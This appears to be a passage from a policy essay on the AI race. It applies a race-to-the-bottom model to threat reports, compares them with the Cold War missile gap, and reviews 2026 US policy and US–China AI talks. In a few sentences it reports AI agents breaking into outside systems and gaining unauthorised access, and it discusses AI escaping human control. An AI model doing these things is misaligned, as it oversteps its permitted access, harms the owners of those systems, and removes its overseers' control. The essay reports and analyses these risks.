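The formula follows from the second team's options. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). Letting the leader win is at least as good for the second team when s is no higher than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to try to win.

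For example, the gap might be 0.2 and enmity 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win, so it would compete. If the leader cut its safety level to 0.4, the second team would expect about 0.2 either way and would have no reason to compete.

| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
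|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |

Greater enmity and a smaller gap both raise the risk. In the last row, the gap is larger than the enmity, so the leader can be completely safe and still win. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real race.

A threat report could raise enmity by showing that a rival state spies on dissidents or plans strikes on Taiwan. Its effect on the perceived gap is less clear. Readers could infer from GTG-1002 that China's hackers are dangerously capable, but also that they preferred an American model to any Chinese one. The distillation claims are similarly ambiguous because they imply that Chinese laboratories are close behind but depend on the companies they copy.

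A mistaken belief about the gap can by itself raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the true gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, but the leader thinks the gap is only 0.1. The leader then cuts its safety level to 0.2, although 0.4 would have been enough to win, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and about 67% if both teams know both capabilities. This finding is a weak argument against publishing threat reports, because the reports mostly describe the people who use models and contain little information about how close a foreign laboratory is to a better one.

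The number of competitors also matters. In the same example, if no team knows its own capability or any other team's, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Describing the race as one between the United States and China can obscure the number of competitors, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also race against one another.

### Assumptions that may fail

In the model, the first team to finish gets all the benefits. But if countries gain power mainly by adopting AI widely, as Jeffrey Ding argues, a country loses much less by finishing second and has less reason to cut precautions.

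*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A government that expected most of the damage to fall on its own hospitals and banks would have more reason to be careful. The disasters in the model result from the winner's lack of precautions, which fits an AI that escapes control better than a foreign spy who misuses a working product.

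Some precautions do not slow a team down in the way the model requires. Protecting an AI system's weights from theft costs money but helps preserve the team's lead. A developer can also test a system for dangerous abilities while engineers continue with other work.

Finally, the teams in the model cannot bargain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could build trust, merge projects or agree to move away from the dangerous outcome. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what makes a race dangerous than for predicting what two governments will do.

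### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The American "missile gap" is the best historical test of what an exaggerated threat can do, because the US government later declassified much of the intelligence. In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Weeks later, it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union had a dangerous and growing lead.

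American intelligence estimates supported that belief until 1961.

| Source | Soviet ICBM strength | Date it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| Estimate of February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers | Mid-1961 |
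| Later count | 4 missiles at one site, Plesetsk | Mid-1960 |

The first three figures appear in a 1968 paper by Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official, included in the CIA's *HISTORY OF THE 'MISSILE GAP'* (1970). The last comes from the military history site Weapons and Warfare, a weaker source, but Stoertz also wrote that even 10–25 proved somewhat high. If we take the September range as correct, the 1960 forecast was about 6 to 20 times too high.

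The analysts knew that the missile worked because they could monitor test flights. But in early 1961 Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing. He wrote that analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but felt that the threat was too important to leave them out. Threat reports are likewise better evidence that something exists than of how much of it there is.

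Institutional interests probably affected the figures as well. According to Stoertz, the Air Force, which was responsible for America's ICBMs, often gave higher estimates than the CIA's director, while the Army often gave lower ones. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) contains the Air Force's argument that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. This argument confuses a rival's hostility with its capability, which the race model treats separately. The same document notes that Soviet propaganda had cultivated an image of great missile strength, so American hawks and Soviet leaders were both encouraging people to overestimate the Soviet force.

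The intelligence agencies did not publish their estimates, but President Eisenhower's supporters and critics used the conclusions in public and compared the forecasts of Soviet strength with planned American forces. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. Stoertz concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, because the Soviet tests and Sputnik had already alarmed people. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the order of events.

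Better intelligence, including satellite photographs, corrected the estimates in 1961, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. His account is good evidence that overestimates increased the build-up, though the armed services and Congress also had their own reasons to want more missiles.

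Correcting a similar mistake about AI could take longer, because satellite photographs can show a missile site but not how many copies of a model exist or what a foreign ministry does with them.

### Policies for building faster

The Trump administration had committed to accelerating AI development before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 in November 2025, so the disclosure cannot have caused that commitment. In January 2025, the president ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July his administration released an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*.

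Earlier reports of misuse may have contributed to the pressure to accelerate. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that authoritarian governments had used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance and to spread propaganda. He also said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. But his answer to foreign misuse was to protect chips and models from theft, and he argued for faster development mostly on the grounds of growth and jobs.

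Trump's own statements in late 2026 rely mainly on money and national leadership. After his September summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", a remark from the coverage in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he said that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, as Frudd reports. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.)

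That last remark is the race model's first assumption, that the winner takes everything. Trump also says the United States leads "by a lot". In the model, a large lead lets the leader take more precautions, but Trump draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

The Pentagon has also moved to use AI faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, twenty days after Anthropic published its report on weapons work in China, Russia and Yemen. Any link between the two is speculative, because a new military command usually takes longer than twenty days to plan and Frudd's account of the announcement does not mention the report.

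Anthropic is the best example of acceleration pressure on a company. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models. According to Semafor, it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This is close to the behaviour the model predicts, because the company's caution now depends on the size of its lead.

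However, the policy is weak evidence about foreign misuse. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it would have faced the same commercial pressure even if no foreign spy had ever used Claude.

### Policies of restriction

Published accusations and government action are most closely connected in the case of distillation. Anthropic made its first accusations in February 2026. The White House offered to share information in April, and in September the security agencies issued an advisory naming all three laboratories that Anthropic had accused. This sequence strongly suggests that the developers' complaints influenced the government, but does not prove it, because the agencies may also have had their own evidence. The agencies warned developers and advised them to make copying harder, which is a form of restriction rather than a call to build faster.

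The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres is harder to connect to misuse. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Chinese companies could use the chips to train models for any customer, so the government did not need a case of espionage to justify the rule.

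Politics inside the administration may explain the timing better. Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict Nvidia's exports, and unproven allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive had drawn attention to the company. China's foreign ministry called those allegations groundless. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks divisions within the administration drove the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

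The administration also has not treated every advanced chip as too dangerous for China. Chinese buyers can get Nvidia's H200 under licence, and Trump suggested that they might be allowed the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. This policy aims to keep the US ahead while leaving China free to use AI.

Restrictions can also provoke the competition they are meant to help win. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and threatened countermeasures. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, although he thinks they are many years behind.

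In the race model, chip controls widen the gap but may increase enmity. Suppose they raise the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of disaster then rises from 60% to 62.5%, even though the leader is further ahead. The controls reduce the risk only if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

### Calls to slow down

Amodei published the most prominent call for restraint from inside the industry on 12 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's threat report. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment.

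A company can adopt outside evaluation on its own because doing so slows it relatively little, but Amodei treated slowing down as a matter for the whole industry and for governments. That is consistent with the race model, in which a leader with a small lead cannot be very cautious and stay ahead unless its rivals are cautious too.

The essay appeared so soon after the threat report that the timing does little to explain why it was written. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, which would be a reason for concern even if no foreign state had misused a model. The summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into outside systems, had also made loss of control harder to dismiss.

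Later calls relied on similar fears. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about people losing control of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She cited warnings from scientists and engineers, and VOA does not report her mentioning foreign spies.

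### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held official talks about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They opened a new dialogue in September 2026, the same month that American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed a system on 20 September for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and left chip controls out of the talks.

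By 26 September both governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, but the American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing did not adopt the new term but said it respected the American wording.

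What would count as an incident was still open. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected several proposals:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the channel to cover agents that gain unauthorised access to systems in either country. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.
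- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

A hotline is more promising for accidents than for deliberate operations. Neither government wants a runaway AI agent in its hospitals, and warning the other side is somewhat embarrassing but gives up no advantage. An intelligence service that uses AI to break into a foreign ministry will not announce this through a hotline. The hotline might still help if the attack spread further than its operators intended, because the other side could ask whether the spread was deliberate.

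Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing this would be useful, but each side may hesitate to reveal tests that expose what its best models can do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. This only partly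 corroborates Bessent's account, because Xi was talking about AI in general.

Even a written version of the agreement would leave much undecided. "Major" could exclude most drone strikes, and "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or only the start of an operation. As Bessent described it, the agreement also includes no way to check whether either army complies.

The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Before that date, they had announced a channel, a schedule and a spoken understanding about military decisions. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, had said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

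The talks are nevertheless evidence that accusations do not make cooperation impossible. The two governments were discussing safety within two weeks of the agencies' 8 September advisory on distillation. The November chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but according to the Chinese account, the leaders still promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent says that human control of military operations has nothing to do with competition.

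### The dispute over race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that describing AI development as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. They say this language encourages haste at the expense of safety and public debate, makes cooperation harder, and can start the race it describes. They would prefer governments to talk about AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

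The missile gap supports their last point, because false beliefs about a Soviet lead helped produce a real American build-up. The 2026 evidence on cooperation is less clear. American officials described AI as a race throughout the year and still opened talks with China, though the rhetoric may have limited what the talks could cover.

A common reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it, and that one side's restraint would only help the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It sets out the reasoning behind this reply as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whether or not the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

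*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared danger may not make both sides stop, however large it is. Ordinarily, the risk of a serious mistake is a reason to wait. But if the winner gains a large advantage and everyone would suffer the catastrophe, the fear of coming second can outweigh the value of waiting.

The danger of a system may not affect a state's decision to build it if a rival would build it anyway. Suppose State B will certainly build a system with a 10% chance of causing a global disaster. If State A builds one first, its system carries the same 10% risk and B's is never used. The world faces a 10% risk either way, so A considers only the benefits of being first and races to build the system.

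The conclusion changes if A's decision affects the total risk. Suppose A would gain 20 by racing and lose 1,000 in a disaster. If A's entry leads both states to take fewer precautions, and the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 15%, A's expected loss grows by 50, which is more than the 20 it gains by racing. A should then hold back even though B will race.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing sacrifices some safety for speed, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think, and that one state's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If that is right, racing is against each state's own interest, so the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether rivals respond to what the leader does or would go just as fast anyway.

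China's behaviour partly supports each side. Its effort to build its own chips is partly a response to American restrictions, as the critics of racing would expect. But China also has its own commercial and military reasons to develop AI, and would probably continue if American companies slowed down.

Threat reports are good evidence that the rivalry is real. State-linked users in China and Russia have used frontier models against foreign governments, and some have used them for weapons work. But most of that activity relied on models that were already available, so it is much weaker evidence that a rival is about to build a decisive capability. It is a reason to improve safeguards, protect model weights and help defenders.

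How much a developer loses through restraint also depends on whether it delays a release or stops training. If it delays the public release of a model that is good at hacking, and lets defenders use the model in the meantime, it loses some sales but keeps its technical lead. It would lose much more by stopping all training for a year. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones, so a single developer that stopped for a year could expect others to pass it. If every American developer stopped, Chinese laboratories might catch up more slowly than that figure suggests, because some of them have been learning from American models.
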